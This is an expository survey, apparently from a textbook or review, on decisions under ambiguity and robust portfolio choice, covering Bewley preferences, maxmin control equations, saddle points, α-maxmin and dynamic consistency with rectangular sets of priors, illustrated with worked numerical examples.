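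In 2010 Larry Epstein published a paradox about the bets on models. The original axioms require a person to evaluate such bets by expected utility, with μ as an ordinary probability. But if nobody tells her how an urn was filled, she may be just as wary of betting on its composition as on the colour of a ball, and then she will make Ellsberg's choices when she bets on the composition too. If so, μ need not be her belief, and the separation between information and taste is no longer justified. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji replied in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (2012) that Epstein's thought experiments pose no paradox and show some advantages of their model over maxmin. A modeller can accommodate his case by making the composition part of the state of the world and placing μ over the ways in which someone might have filled the urn. This works, but the modeller has to know which bets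 are on offer before deciding what μ should describe.

### Leaving some actions unranked

Truman Bewley kept independence in full and gave up completeness, the requirement that a person can rank any two actions. His 1986 theory is also a theory of a set of priors, but the set acts as a panel that has to be unanimous. As Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, state it,

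f is at least as good as g if and only if E_p[u(f)] ≥ E_p[u(g)] for every p in M

If the ranking is complete, M contains a single prior and the rule reduces to expected utility. Even when the ranking is incomplete, any two sure outcomes can still be compared, so the gaps come only from uncertainty, not from indecision about tastes.

Our investor cannot rank the bet against refusing it, because the bet is better for chances above 0.375 and worse for chances below. Bewley assumed inertia, meaning that a person leaves the status quo only for something she definitely prefers, so she does not take the bet. She would take it if the loss were below about 43, which is also where a maxmin investor would accept. If she already holds the bet, Bewley's agent keeps it, because giving it up is not better for every chance she considers possible, while the maxmin agent would pay up to 12 to be rid of it.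 An observer therefore needs to know the starting point of Bewley's agent to predict her choice.

Sometimes a person has to choose even though she has no firm ranking. Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler (2010) model her with two rankings, an incomplete one for comparisons she finds beyond dispute and a complete one for choices she is forced to make. If she is cautious whenever the first ranking leaves a comparison open, she uses maxmin with the same set of priors. *Objective Rationality Foundations for (Dynamic) α-MEU* (Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq, 2020) replaces caution with a milder condition. She must choose one action over another only if both its worst case and its best case are better, and the result is α-maxmin. In our example, she is certain that the bet is better than a sure loss of 12 and worse than a sure gain of 36, and α determines where between these two figures she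 values it. An observer who sees both rankings can identify α and the set of priors.

### When every model in the set may be wrong

All the rules so far leave open what the set contains. For a maxmin investor it is natural to assume that one of the models in it is true. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, drop that assumption. They distinguish structured models, which a person proposes because theory or evidence supports them, from unstructured models, which have no such support and serve only to test how badly things could go if the structured models are slightly wrong. For a stock, the structured models might be those with a constant Sharpe ratio between 0.2 and 0.4, and the unstructured ones might include any irregular path for the expected return. The rule is

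V(f) = min over all p of { E_p[u(f)] + c · min over q in M of R(p, q) }

where M holds the structured models. Since the order of the two minimisations does not matter, the investor can calculate the multiplier value for each structured model in turn and take the lowest. For our bet the lowest is always at q = 0.3. It is −14.6 with c = 1,000 and −32.6 with c = 100. When c is infinite the rule becomes maxmin, so in their terms a maxmin agent is averse to ambiguity but neutral towards misspecification. The two attitudes come from two different parts of the formula, M and c. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, also worked out preferences that include both concerns, for decisions that unfold over time.

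The axioms use two rankings. The first ranks f above g only if the multiplier value of f is at least as high as that of g for every structured model. Like Bewley's ranking, it is incomplete. The second cautiously extends the first to every pair.

An action is never worth more under this rule than under maxmin with the same set M, so the rule makes the problem of pessimism worse if the investor leaves M unchanged. But a wide set is useful largely because all the obvious models may be wrong, and the penalty already allows for that, so she can use a narrower set. With structured chances from 0.4 to 0.5 and c = 1,000, the bet is worth about 1 and she takes it. Allowing for this error separately also matters when she learns from data, because more observations help her choose among the structured models even though none of them may be true.

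The table lists the values, using the interval from 0.3 to 0.6 for rules that need a set of probabilities and 0.45 for rules that need a single probability.

| Rule | What it gives up from expected utility | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | nothing | +12 |
| Maxmin | independence, except for mixtures with sure outcomes | −12 |
| α-maxmin, α = 0.5 | the same, without a general liking for hedges | +12 |
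| Multiplier, c = 100 | independence, though it keeps the sure-thing principle | −15.5 |
| Multiplier, c = 1,000 | the same | +8.9 |
| Smooth, a = 0.01 | part of both independence and the sure-thing principle | +9.1 |
| Smooth, a = 0.1 | the same | −5.2 |
| Bewley | completeness | unranked, so she keeps the status quo |
| Ambiguity and misspecification, c = 1,000 | independence | −14.6 |

### Is it rational to be averse to ambiguity?

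The oldest argument against ambiguity aversion comes from Howard Raiffa, who published it in 1961 in response to Ellsberg. Greinecker and Kuzmics give a version with two urns of 100 balls, one with 49 white and 51 black and the other with an unknown mix. A person can bet on white from the known urn, or on white or black from the unknown urn, and all three bets pay the same prize. Someone averse to ambiguity may choose the known urn, which gives her a 49% chance of winning. But if she tossed a coin to decide which colour to bet on from the unknown urn, her chance would be 50% whatever the mix. More generally, any choice that no single prior can justify is worse, in every state, than some random choice among the available actions.

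Raiffa's argument proves less than it seems to. The rules in this family satisfy monotonicity, so a person who follows one of them and can choose the coin toss as a package prefers it to the known urn. Raiffa has shown that her aversion to ambiguity disappears when she can randomise, which limits what the theory can explain. Greinecker and Kuzmics use limit orders to extend this point to traders. But Raiffa has not shown that she chooses badly when she can't randomise. His argument also requires her to stick to the result of the toss. Once the coin has come up black, she holds a bet with unknown odds, and a maxmin agent who considers every mix possible would rather switch back to the known urn.

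In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein made a broader attack. They argued that economists who treat Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most of them would call absurd, such as turning down free information. With Ellsberg's three-colour urn, a typical person prefers a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. Suppose that before the bet is settled she will learn whether the ball is yellow, and may then change her bet. If it is not yellow, she has to choose between black and red, and may well want red. She may pay not to be told, because she foresees abandoning the plan she now thinks best. A person who follows Savage's axioms never does this. Al-Najjar and Weinstein concluded that Ellsberg's choices are mistakes. They thought people learn to avoid unknown odds in ordinary life, where somebody else may have rigged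 them, and then apply the habit to an experiment in which nobody has.

Marciano Siniscalchi, replying in the same journal, accepted that people averse to ambiguity may refuse information but denied that this is absurd. In the example, news about the ball also makes it harder for the person to stick to her plan, so she weighs the information against the loss of commitment. Sujoy Mukerji, one of the three economists who developed the smooth model, answered that many of the objections do not apply to more recent models of ambiguity. A rectangular set of priors also removes the reversal, but in Ellsberg's urn it would change her first choice, so that she would prefer red or yellow from the start.

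Some of the disagreement is about how much authority Savage's axioms have. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, note that Savage introduced the principle only as an informal idea about dominance, to motivate a formal axiom of separability. The informal idea is hard to reject, and an agent who follows maxmin never chooses an action that is worse in every state than another available action. But she violates separability, because a payoff that two actions share can hedge one and not the other. An investor who considers hedging a good reason for a choice will not be persuaded by an axiom that excludes it, but she should expect to find some free information unwelcome, or to need a way to commit to her plans.

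## Solving for the best portfolio

Once an investor has a set of price models and a decision rule, she can calculate her best portfolio. Most exact solutions use the maxmin rule, and researchers usually find them by treating the problem as a game. The investor picks her holdings, and an imaginary opponent then picks the model from her set that gives those holdings the lowest expected utility.

### The investor and her opponent

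Suppose our investor wants the highest expected utility of her wealth at some future date T, and her set of priors is κ-ignorance with κ = 0.1. The Sharpe ratio is then 0.3 + g, and the opponent picks the distortion g between −0.1 and 0.1. If she keeps a constant share φ in the stock and the opponent keeps g constant, her portfolio is worth as much to her as a sure investment that grows each year at the rate

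G(φ, g) = r + φσ(θ + g) − ½γφ²σ² = 0.02 + 0.2φ(0.3 + g) − 0.06φ²

She wants G to be high and the opponent wants it to be low. A saddle point is a share φ* and a distortion g* such that neither player gains by changing alone:

G(φ, g*) ≤ G(φ*, g*) ≤ G(φ*, g) for all φ and g

The saddle point here is a share of one third and a distortion of −0.1. If the opponent stays at −0.1, G is 0.02 + 0.04φ − 0.06φ², which is highest at φ = 1/3, where it equals 2.67%. If the investor stays at one third, G is 0.0333 + 0.0667g, which is lowest at g = −0.1, where it again equals 2.67%.

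A share of one third therefore guarantees her 2.67% whichever model is true. No other share guarantees more, because the opponent can hold her to 2.67% by staying at −0.1. It makes no difference who moves first:

max over φ of [min over g of G] = min over g of [max over φ of G]

The left side can never exceed the right, and a saddle point makes them equal. The equality is useful because the right side contains only ordinary Merton problems. The investor acts as if they trusted a single model, the worst-case prior, in which the stock returns 6% on average. Merton's rule with a Sharpe ratio of 0.2 then gives a stock share of one third.

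### Solving the control equation

So far both players have kept their choices constant. To let them react to time and wealth, write V(t, w) for the highest expected utility that the investor can guarantee herself from date t if her wealth is then w. When both play as well as they can, V neither rises nor falls on average as time passes. Itô's rule, which gives the average change in a function of a random path, turns this condition into an equation (subscripts are partial derivatives):

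max over φ, min over g of { V_t + [r + φσ(θ + g)]·wV_w + ½φ²σ²·w²V_ww } = 0

with V(T, w) = u(w) at the end. Mathematicians call it the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman–Isaacs equation. For power utility it takes three steps to solve.

We can solve for the opponent's choice first, because g appears only in the term φσg·wV_w. More wealth is better, so V_w is positive, and the opponent picks g = −κ if the investor holds the stock and g = +κ if she has sold it short. Either way, the term becomes −κσ|φ|·wV_w.

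Next, guess that V is the utility of a sure investment growing at some rate h, so that V(t, w) = u(w·exp(h(T − t))). Then V_t = −h·wV_w and w²V_ww = −γ·wV_w. Dividing the equation by wV_w leaves

h = max over φ of { r + φσθ − κσ|φ| − ½γφ²σ² }

Finally, find the best φ. If she holds the stock, the slope of the expression in braces is σ(θ − κ) − γφσ², which is zero at φ = (θ − κ)/(γσ) as long as θ is above κ. If θ lies between zero and κ, the slope is negative for every positive φ, so she should hold nothing. A negative premium gives the mirror image. In general:

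- if |θ| > κ, she puts a share (|θ| − κ)/(γσ) into the stock, buying if θ is positive and selling short if it is negative;
- if |θ| ≤ κ, she holds none of it.

The horizon T has dropped out, as it does in Merton's problem. The table gives our investor's share at several ambiguity widths. It also gives the sure yearly growth equivalent to the portfolio, both if her estimate is right and if the true Sharpe ratio is at the bottom of her interval.

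| κ | Share in the stock | Worth if the Sharpe ratio is 0.3 | Worth if it is 0.3 − κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.50% | 3.50% |
| 0.05 | 42% | 3.46% | 3.04% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 3.33% | 2.67% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 2.83% | 2.17% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 2.00% | 2.00% |

With κ = 0.1, caution costs her 0.17 percentage points a year if her estimate was right. If the Sharpe ratio is really 0.2, caution gains her the same amount, because a half share would then be worth 2.5%.

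With several stocks, the result depends on the shape of the set. If their random shocks are independent and each has its own interval, the investor applies the rule to each stock separately. *The Robust Merton Problem of an Ambiguity Averse Investor* (Biagini and Pınar, 2015) instead uses an ellipsoid for the drifts, which limits the combined size of the errors and so suits an investor who doubts that all her estimates are wrong at once. She then multiplies every position in Merton's portfolio by the same factor, 1 − κ/|θ|, where |θ| is the Sharpe ratio of the best portfolio. For example, if two independent stocks have Sharpe ratios of 0.3 and 0.08 and the width κ is 0.1, she buys only the better one with separate intervals but keeps 68% of Merton's position in both with an ellipsoid.

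### Prices at which nobody trades

The clearest difference between this investor and one who trusts a model is that she holds nothing over a range of Sharpe ratios. Lin and Riedel credit the observation to James Dow and Sérgio Werlang, who put it in terms of prices in 1992. Suppose she thinks that the average value of a share in a year's time is between $106 and $110. With an interest rate of 2%, she buys if today's price is below 106/1.02 = $103.92 and sells short if it is above 110/1.02 = $107.84. Between these prices she does neither. If she were sure that the average was $108, she would stay out of the market at only one price, $105.88.

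The range exists because the penalty for ambiguity shrinks in proportion to the position, while the penalty for risk shrinks with its square. A position of 1% of her wealth in the original stock earns a premium of 0.06 percentage points a year. The ambiguity penalty, κσ|φ|, is 0.02 points, and the risk penalty, ½γφ²σ², is 0.0006 points. For still smaller positions, the risk penalty becomes negligible, but the ambiguity penalty remains a third of the premium. If it exceeded the premium, no position would be worthwhile, however small. Her risk aversion therefore affects how much she buys but not whether she buys.

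Lin and Riedel set the worst-case drift equal to the interest rate, which makes the Sharpe ratio zero, whenever the rate lies inside the interval of drifts. In the overly wide set with κ = 0.39, for example, the lowest Sharpe ratio is −0.09. If she put that into Merton's rule, she would short stock worth 15% of her wealth. The opponent would then switch to the highest, 0.69, and her portfolio would be worth −0.2% a year, when the bank pays 2%. If she holds no stock, she earns the bank's 2% under every model, but holding none is her best reply only to a Sharpe ratio of zero.

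They also find a parallel result for saving and borrowing. Suppose the interest rate is uncertain, between 1% and 3%. A saver's worst case is the low rate and a borrower's is the high one. An investor with γ = 1 and a worst-case drift of 6% would want to put 125% of her wealth in the stock if she could borrow at 1%, but only 75% if the rate were 3%. Her best choice is to put all her wealth in the stock and neither save nor borrow. Lin and Riedel connect this with the reluctance to lend and borrow after the 2008 financial crisis. Our investor, with γ = 3, still saves, but she raises her share in the stock from 33% to 42% because her worst case is now a 1% interest rate.

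### A penalty instead of an interval

In 2004 Pascal Maenhout replaced the interval with a penalty on relative entropy, following Hansen and Sargent. A distortion g adds ½g² a year to the entropy. If the penalty per unit of entropy were fixed, our investor would worry less about errors in the model as she grew richer. With γ = 3, doubling her wealth cuts the effect of a 1% loss on her utility to a quarter, so for the same share the opponent would choose a distortion only a quarter as large. Maenhout avoided this by scaling the penalty to the investor's utility. For power utility, the penalty is g²/(2ϑ)·wV_w a year, where a higher ϑ means less trust in the reference model.

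The opponent now minimises φσg + g²/(2ϑ), so he picks g = −ϑφσ, and the last form of the control equation becomes

h = max over φ of { r + φσθ − ½(γ + ϑ)φ²σ² }

The best share is θ/((γ + ϑ)σ). With ϑ = 1.5, the share is 0.3/(4.5 × 0.2) = ⅓ and the distortion is −1.5 × ⅓ × 0.2 = −0.1, both the same as before.

A limit on the distortion and a penalty for it both restrain the opponent, and for a given limit there is a penalty that makes him choose the same model. Guan and colleagues prove a general duality of this kind for an investor who expects a payment whose distribution is uncertain. But the matching penalty changes with the circumstances. If the interest rate rises to 6% while the expected return on the stock stays at 8%, θ falls to 0.1. The investor with the limit κ = 0.1 then holds no stock, while the one with the penalty ϑ = 1.5 keeps 11% in it. Under the penalty she holds some stock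 at any positive premium, just as an ordinary investor with a risk aversion of 4.5 would.

The drawback of scaling the penalty is that its size then depends on V, which is itself part of the solution, so the criterion is no longer the multiplier rule that Strzalecki derived from axioms. The main justification for scaling is that it gives simple formulas and the same share at every level of wealth.

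### Uncertain volatility

Now suppose she is sure that the stock earns 6 percentage points more than the bank, but the volatility can follow any path between 15% and 25%. Leaving out consumption, the control equation of Lin and Riedel is

max over φ, min over σ of { V_t + [r + φ(μ − r)]·wV_w + ½φ²σ²·w²V_ww } = 0

where μ is the stock's expected return. A risk-averse investor has a negative V_ww, so the opponent always picks the highest volatility. She uses Merton's rule with 25% and holds 0.06/(3 × 0.25²) = 0.32 of her wealth in the stock. If the expected return is also uncertain, anywhere from 6% to 10%, the opponent picks the lowest return as well and her share falls to 21%.

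This answer assumes that the opponent can combine any return with any volatility. Lin and Riedel mention a specification from Epstein and Ji in which the two rise together. Suppose that the lowest return, 6%, goes with the lowest variance, 0.15², and that each further point of return adds 0.01 to the variance, up to 10% and 0.25². The opponent can then raise the volatility only by giving her a higher return. As long as she holds less than two thirds of her wealth in the stock, the extra return benefits her more than the extra risk hurts her, so he picks the lowest return and variance. Her share is 0.04/(3 × 0.15²), or 59%. The same ranges of return and volatility can therefore lead to a share of 21% or 59%, depending on how she thinks the two are connected.

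Biagini and Pınar let the uncertainty about the drift grow with the volatility. Suppose the true return can differ from 8% by up to κ times the volatility. With κ = 0.1, the worst case is a volatility of 25% and a return of 5.5%, and she holds 19%.

The derivation is much like the one for the drift but needs different mathematics. Events that are impossible under one volatility may be possible under another, so a calculation of trading gains that is valid in one model may not be valid in the others. Lin and Riedel therefore replace Brownian motion with Shige Peng's G-Brownian motion, for which they specify only bounds on the accumulated variance. They admit only trading and consumption plans for which the wealth equation holds under every model at once, which leaves the investor fewer plans than she has in Merton's problem. They can then use the familiar argument that V does not drift.

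### Letting the opponent move first

Because the order of moves does not matter at a saddle point, one can also solve the game from the opponent's side. Marie-Claire Quenez and Alexander Schied developed this dual method for robust portfolio problems in the 2000s, and Schied surveyed the field with Hans Föllmer and Stefan Weber in 2009.

The method starts with an ordinary problem for each model Q in the set. Suppose that the investor can reproduce any payoff X by trading, at a cost of E[ZX], where E is the average under the reference model P and Z is the pricing kernel, which is high in states where a dollar is expensive. Her best payoff under Q satisfies

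u′(X) = yZ/(dQ/dP)

where the number y makes the cost equal to her wealth. She buys more in states that are cheap and in states that Q makes more likely. The method then looks for the model that makes the value of this best payoff as low as possible. For a constant Sharpe ratio s, Merton's problem is worth a sure growth rate of r + s²/(2γ). The opponent picks the s in the interval that is closest to zero. For our investor this is 0.2, and her share of one third follows without a control equation.

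For harder problems the usual approach is to combine the two steps. Define ũ(y) as the maximum over x of u(x) − xy. Then for any number y > 0 and any model Q in the set, no plan that starts with wealth w can guarantee an expected utility above

E_Q[ũ(yZ/(dQ/dP))] + yw

If there is a saddle point, the value of the game is the lowest such upper bound over y and Q. This minimisation does not involve trading strategies, which is useful when the strategies are complicated.

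The dual view is useful when correlations are uncertain. In *Robust Markowitz mean-variance portfolio selection under ambiguous covariance matrix* (2016), the worst-case covariance matrix minimizes the reward for taking risk. Suppose two stocks have Sharpe ratios of 0.3 and 0.1 and a correlation ρ somewhere between 0 and 0.5. The squared Sharpe ratio of the best portfolio is (0.10 − 0.06ρ)/(1 − ρ²), which is lowest at ρ = 1/3, where it equals 0.09. The first stock alone does as well, so the investor holds only that stock. If she knew the correlation was zero, she would hold both.

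### Recent results with Wasserstein sets

A Wasserstein set around past returns leads to a similar trade-off. Blanchet and colleagues restate the result that, for a portfolio held fixed over one period, the lowest average return over the set is the estimated average minus √δ times the size of the position, where δ is the set's radius in squared units. With one stock, the subtracted term has the same form as the kinked penalty κσ|φ|, and a √δ of two percentage points has the same effect as κ = 0.1.

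When utility is not linear, the worst-case expected utility for N past returns x₁, …, x_N and a radius δ (now in plain units) is

max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λδ + (1/N)·Σⱼ min over x of [u(x) + λ|x − xⱼ|] }

where u(x) is short for the utility of holding the portfolio when the return is x. The opponent moves each past return to wherever it hurts most and pays λ for each unit of distance. The difficulty is that he can move it anywhere, so with many stocks a computer would have to search a huge space. *Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization* (2026) replaces the search with a finite approximation and proves guarantees about how close it is to the original problem.

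Blanchet and colleagues use the dual method to solve their continuous-time problem, which has a Wasserstein ball around the distribution of the drift. They prove that the order of moves does not matter, using a theorem of Maurice Sion that requires expected utility to be concave in the portfolio and linear in the distribution. For each distribution, a formula already gives the best strategy of an investor who learns about the drift. Blanchet and colleagues approximate the worst distribution for a small radius by shifting each possible drift in the direction that lowers the investor's value fastest. If she put all the weight on a drift of 8% and √δ were two percentage points, the shift would lower the drift to 6%, and she would start with about a third of her wealth in the stock.

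They tested the method on 20 simulated stocks in eight settings, with 100 runs of each. In all eight, its average Sharpe ratio was higher than that of a method that renews the distortion at every instant, by 0.16 to 0.50, and higher than that of the same learning strategy without robustness, by only 0.005 to 0.02. In six settings, at least one of two simpler robust methods did better. These rebalanced only every two to four trading days and did not learn in between. The Sharpe ratios varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 to 3.6, so each average has a standard error of about 0.2 to 0.4, and most of these gaps are hard to distinguish from luck. The gain over the non-robust strategy is probably tiny because the set is small. In a similar experiment the data-driven δ was about 0.001, which shifts each drift by only 0.7 percentage points if it is spread evenly over 20 stocks.

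The portfolios were also far larger than our investor's. Leverage averaged about 5 times for Blanchet and colleagues' method, 7 times for the strategy without robustness and 13 times for the strategy that renews the distortions. They used the same radius for that last strategy as for their own method and note that it is not the best radius for that strategy, so the comparison favours their method.

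*Robust Bayesian Portfolio Optimization with Discrepancy-based Posterior Ambiguity* (2026) instead places the ambiguity in the investor's beliefs after seeing the data. It returns to an Isaacs-type control equation, but uses a modified version in the derivation because the original is too complex to work with directly.

### Recent results with α-maxmin

Suppose instead that an investor gives weight α = 0.75 to the worst case and 1 − α = 0.25 to the best, that κ = 0.1, and that she must commit to a constant share until date T. Her best share is 41% with one year to go and 38% with 25 years to go. The gap between the worst and best cases grows with the length of the period, and because her utility is so sensitive to low wealth, the worst case dominates her choice over long periods. If she commits to 38% for 25 years, she will therefore want to switch to 41% when one year remains.

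There are two common remedies. The first, from *Dynamically Consistent α-Maxmin Expected Utility* (Beißner, Lin and Riedel, 2020), is to mix the worst and best cases at every instant instead of over the whole period. The term κσ|φ| in the control equation then becomes (2α − 1)κσ|φ|, so for α of at least one half the share is (|θ| − (2α − 1)κ)/(γσ), or 42% for our investor at any horizon. The second is to keep the original criterion and look for an equilibrium between the investor's present and future selves, a plan that none of them wants to leave. *Optimal Investment Strategy for α-Robust Utility Maximization Problem* derives equations for two kinds of equilibrium strategy under power utility, and for an investor who can commit to a plan.

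Fan, He and Wu (2025), in *Dynamic Asset Pricing with α-MEU Model*, use such an equilibrium to find the prices at which a typical investor is content to hold all the assets in the economy. These prices are the same as if she trusted a single model with a constant distortion between −κ and κ. When her risk aversion is above 1 and α is at least one half, more ambiguity makes this model more pessimistic, which lowers the interest rate and raises the reward for holding shares. The effect is too small to explain the data. Using consumption figures from 1933 to 2022, they needed a risk aversion above 20 to match the actual reward for holding shares, even with very high ambiguity and ambiguity aversion, and shares in the model were still much less volatile than real ones.

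Chen and Xu solve a static version for an investor who will receive a payment whose connection with the market is unknown. Suppose her portfolio will be worth 90 or 110 and the payment will be 0 or 20, with equal chances. In the worst case the two are high together or low together, and her total is 90 or 130. In the best case they offset each other, and her total is always 110. For the exponential utilities they use, only the separate distributions of the portfolio and the payment matter, so they can search over distributions of wealth instead of trading strategies. The best distribution solves a pair of differential equations, which generally need a computer to solve.

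### Checking a solution

A solution to the control equation starts as a guess, and a verification theorem confirms that it is right. For our investor with κ = 0.1 the guess was V(t, w) = u(w·exp(h(T − t))) with h = 2.67%. Dividing the average change in V per year by wV_w gives

0.2φ(0.3 + g) − 0.06φ² − 0.0067

If g = −0.1, this expression equals −0.06(φ − ⅓)², which is never positive. V then cannot rise on average, however she varies her share over time, so she cannot expect more utility at the end than V(0, w). If φ = ⅓, the expression equals 0.067(g + 0.1), which is never negative for g in the interval. V then cannot fall on average, whatever the opponent does, so she can expect at least V(0, w). One third is therefore the best share. *Robust Utility Maximization with Drift and Volatility Uncertainty* (2019) gives the corresponding conditions when drift and volatility are both uncertain.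 Under the worst model for each strategy, V must not rise on average, and for the best strategy it must stay level.

Many papers find the guess in the same way as *Robust exploratory mean-variance problem with drift uncertainty* (2021). It solves the ordinary problem for each fixed drift, finds the worst drift, and then proves that this drift and the best strategy against it form an equilibrium. The proof is needed because, as the example with the short position showed, the best strategy against one bad model can do badly under another.

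A similar test works for numerical solutions. Suppose a program returns a share of 40% and a distortion of −0.08. The worst model for that share gives 2.64%, so she can guarantee at least this much. The best share for that distortion gives 2.81%, so she cannot guarantee more than that. The true value lies between the two, and a large gap is a sign that the program has not converged or that there is no saddle point.

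### When there is no saddle point

A small change to the example removes the saddle point. Suppose she is sure that the Sharpe ratio is 0.3, but the volatility can be anywhere from 15% to 25%, so that a more volatile stock also earns a higher premium. Then

G(φ, σ) = 0.02 + 0.3φσ − 1.5φ²σ²

If the opponent moves first, she adjusts her share to his volatility, from 67% at a volatility of 15% to 40% at 25%, and always gets 3.5%. If she moves first, her best share is 50%. The opponent then picks either 15% or 25%, and both leave her with 3.41%. The order of moves now matters because, for a fixed share, G is highest at some middle volatility and falls on both sides, so the opponent picks one end of the range. No share and volatility are best responses to each other.

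The two-step recipe goes wrong in this example. Every volatility looks equally bad when the opponent moves first, so an investor might choose 15% and hold 67%, which is worth only 2.83% if the volatility is 25%. The dual method also gives too high a value, 3.5%. Blanchet and colleagues point out that the value found with the opponent moving first is still an upper bound, and they suggest that solving the problem in this order may be a pragmatic way to get some robustness.

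Chong and Liang (2024), in *Robust forward investment and consumption under drift and volatility uncertainties*, solve this problem by letting the opponent choose the volatility at random. In our example he would choose 25% with a probability of 37.5% and 15% otherwise. The average volatility is then 18.75% and the average variance 0.0375. Her best reply is 0.3 × 0.1875/(3 × 0.0375) = 50%, which is worth 3.41%, so the order of moves no longer matters. Chong and Liang do this for a market in which each stock has its own uncertain drift and volatility, the market-wide volatility is known but random, and some risks cannot be hedged. They prove that the strategy they find with random volatility choices is also optimal in the original market, where the opponent cannot randomize. Their investor has no fixed final date. She starts with today's preferences, which then evolve with the market, and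 her risk aversion is below 1, lower than our investor's.

Uncertain volatility does not always cause this trouble. When the premium is known, as in Lin and Riedel's problem, the volatility enters the control equation only through the variance, and linearly, so there is a saddle point at the highest volatility. Before relying on a worst-case model, an investor should therefore check what her set of models holds fixed when the volatility changes.

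## Keeping choices consistent over time while learning

Solving a portfolio problem gives an investor a holding for today and a plan for every later date. If she trusts one price model and updates by Bayes' rule, she will still want to follow the plan later. If she instead has a set of priors and uses the maxmin rule, she may want to abandon the plan, because news can change which prior is worst for her.

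### How news can overturn a plan

*Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) illustrates the problem using Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. A bettor thinks the probability λ of drawing black is between 1/6 and 1/2, so the probability of yellow is 2/3 − λ. Winning has a utility of 1 and losing 0, and she values each bet at its lowest expected utility. A bet on red or yellow has an expected utility of 1 − λ, which is lowest at λ = 1/2, so she values it at 1/2. A bet on black or yellow has an expected utility of 2/3 whatever λ is, so she chooses it, as Ellsberg's respondents commonly did.

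Suppose someone now draws a ball, tells her only that it is not yellow, and lets her change her bet. She updates each prior by Bayes' rule:

p(red | not yellow) = (1/3)/(1/3 + λ)

The chance of red now runs from 2/5 to 2/3 and the chance of black from 1/3 to 3/5. Her bet on black or yellow is worth 1/3 and the bet on red or yellow is worth 2/5, so she wants to switch. If the ball had been yellow, both bets would have won. She therefore rejects a bet at the start that she will later find at least as good as the one she chose, whatever she learns.

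She wants to switch because yellow hedged her bet on black, and the news has removed the hedge.

### Rectangular sets

Epstein and Schneider's remedy is to change the set of priors. In the original set, her beliefs about the first step and the second are tied together. A low chance of yellow (1/6) always goes with a low chance of red among the other balls (2/5), because both follow from a large number of black balls. A rectangular set breaks this tie by including every combination. If the news is whether an event F has happened, the set M is rectangular when, for any three priors m, p and q in it, it also contains

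m(F) · p(· | F) + m(not F) · q(· | not F)

With more dates, the same must hold at each date and after every history.

In the smallest rectangular set that contains the bettor's priors, the chance of yellow lies between 1/6 and 1/2, and the chance of red among the other colours lies between 2/5 and 2/3, independently. Both bets are worth least when yellow has its lowest chance:

- red or yellow: 1/6 + 5/6 × 2/5 = 1/2
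- black or yellow: 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/3 = 4/9

| Bet | Before the news, original set | After "not yellow" | Before the news, rectangular set |
|---|---|---|---|
| red or yellow | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 1/3 | 4/9 |

She now prefers red or yellow from the start and has no reason to switch. Epstein and Schneider prove that this holds generally. People who apply the maxmin rule after every piece of news keep to their plans if and only if their set is rectangular and they update it prior by prior. They can then value a plan by working backwards:

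V(t) = min over one-step-ahead beliefs of E[utility at t + β·V(t+1)]

where β discounts the future. Any choice of one-step-ahead beliefs generates exactly one rectangular set. κ-ignorance is of this kind, since the opponent can choose the distortion afresh at every moment, and this is why our investor's share of one third stays best at every date.

With the rectangular set, the bettor no longer makes the Ellsberg choice, and she no longer uses the one probability she knows. The chance of red in this set runs from 1/5 to 5/9, as if the urn held between 18 and 50 red balls, although she knows that it holds 30. She values a bet on red at 1/5 but a lottery with a known chance of one third at 1/3. Epstein and Schneider reply that the set representing her choices need not be the set of laws she thinks possible, because it also reflects her reasoning backwards from later decisions. That explains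 how she can know the number of red balls and still choose this way, but it does not make the choice more sensible. They accept that consistency is problematic in this example but argue that it is natural in most models of markets, where people describe their uncertainty one step at a time.

How much a set has to grow depends on the order in which news arrives. If the bettor were going to learn whether the ball is red, her original set would already be rectangular. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) raises this as a concern for statisticians, because a set that is rectangular for one order of information may not be rectangular for the order in which they will see their data. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) shows that adding a stage of partial news can by itself increase perceived ambiguity. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (2023) extends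 the condition beyond maxmin to a broad class of preferences, which gives experimenters a simple test of consistency.

If an investor makes decisions monthly and her set of models is an entropy ball with a radius of 0.125, one model in the ball puts the whole distortion, g, into the next month. Then ½g²/12 = 0.125, so g is −1.73 and her Sharpe ratio for that month is −1.43. A rectangular set containing the ball must allow this distortion every month, so she would hold no stock. Epstein and Schneider suggest limiting entropy separately at each step instead, which keeps the distortions small and the set rectangular.

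### Commitment, foresight and selective updating

The bettor could also keep her original priors and commit to a bet in advance. If she can commit to black or yellow, her plan is worth 2/3. If she can't, she will end up betting on red or yellow, which is worth 1/2 judged at the start. With a prize of $100 and linear utility, she would pay up to $16.67 to be able to commit, or to avoid hearing the news.

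If she cannot commit, she can still foresee what she will do. Robert Strotz proposed this approach, consistent planning, in the 1950s, and economists usually describe it as a game between a person's present and later selves. Suppose that before the draw someone offers her $55 to give up betting. If she ignores her later change of mind, she refuses, because she thinks her plan is worth $66.67. If she foresees the change, she knows that playing on is worth only $50 and takes the money. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, showed that assumptions about a single person's preferences over decision trees fully characterise consistent planning. Economists can therefore test for it with choices between trees, without assuming that a person literally has several selves.

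Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, let the bettor keep both the Ellsberg choices and her plans. She updates only some of her priors, selected according to her plan and the alternatives she had. If she planned to bet on black or yellow and then learns that the ball is not yellow, she could drop the priors that give black a probability below 1/3. A bet on black is then worth 1/2 and a bet on red 2/5, so she keeps to her plan. If she had planned to bet on red alone rather than black alone, she could drop the priors that give black more than 1/3, and red would be worth 1/2 and black 1/3.

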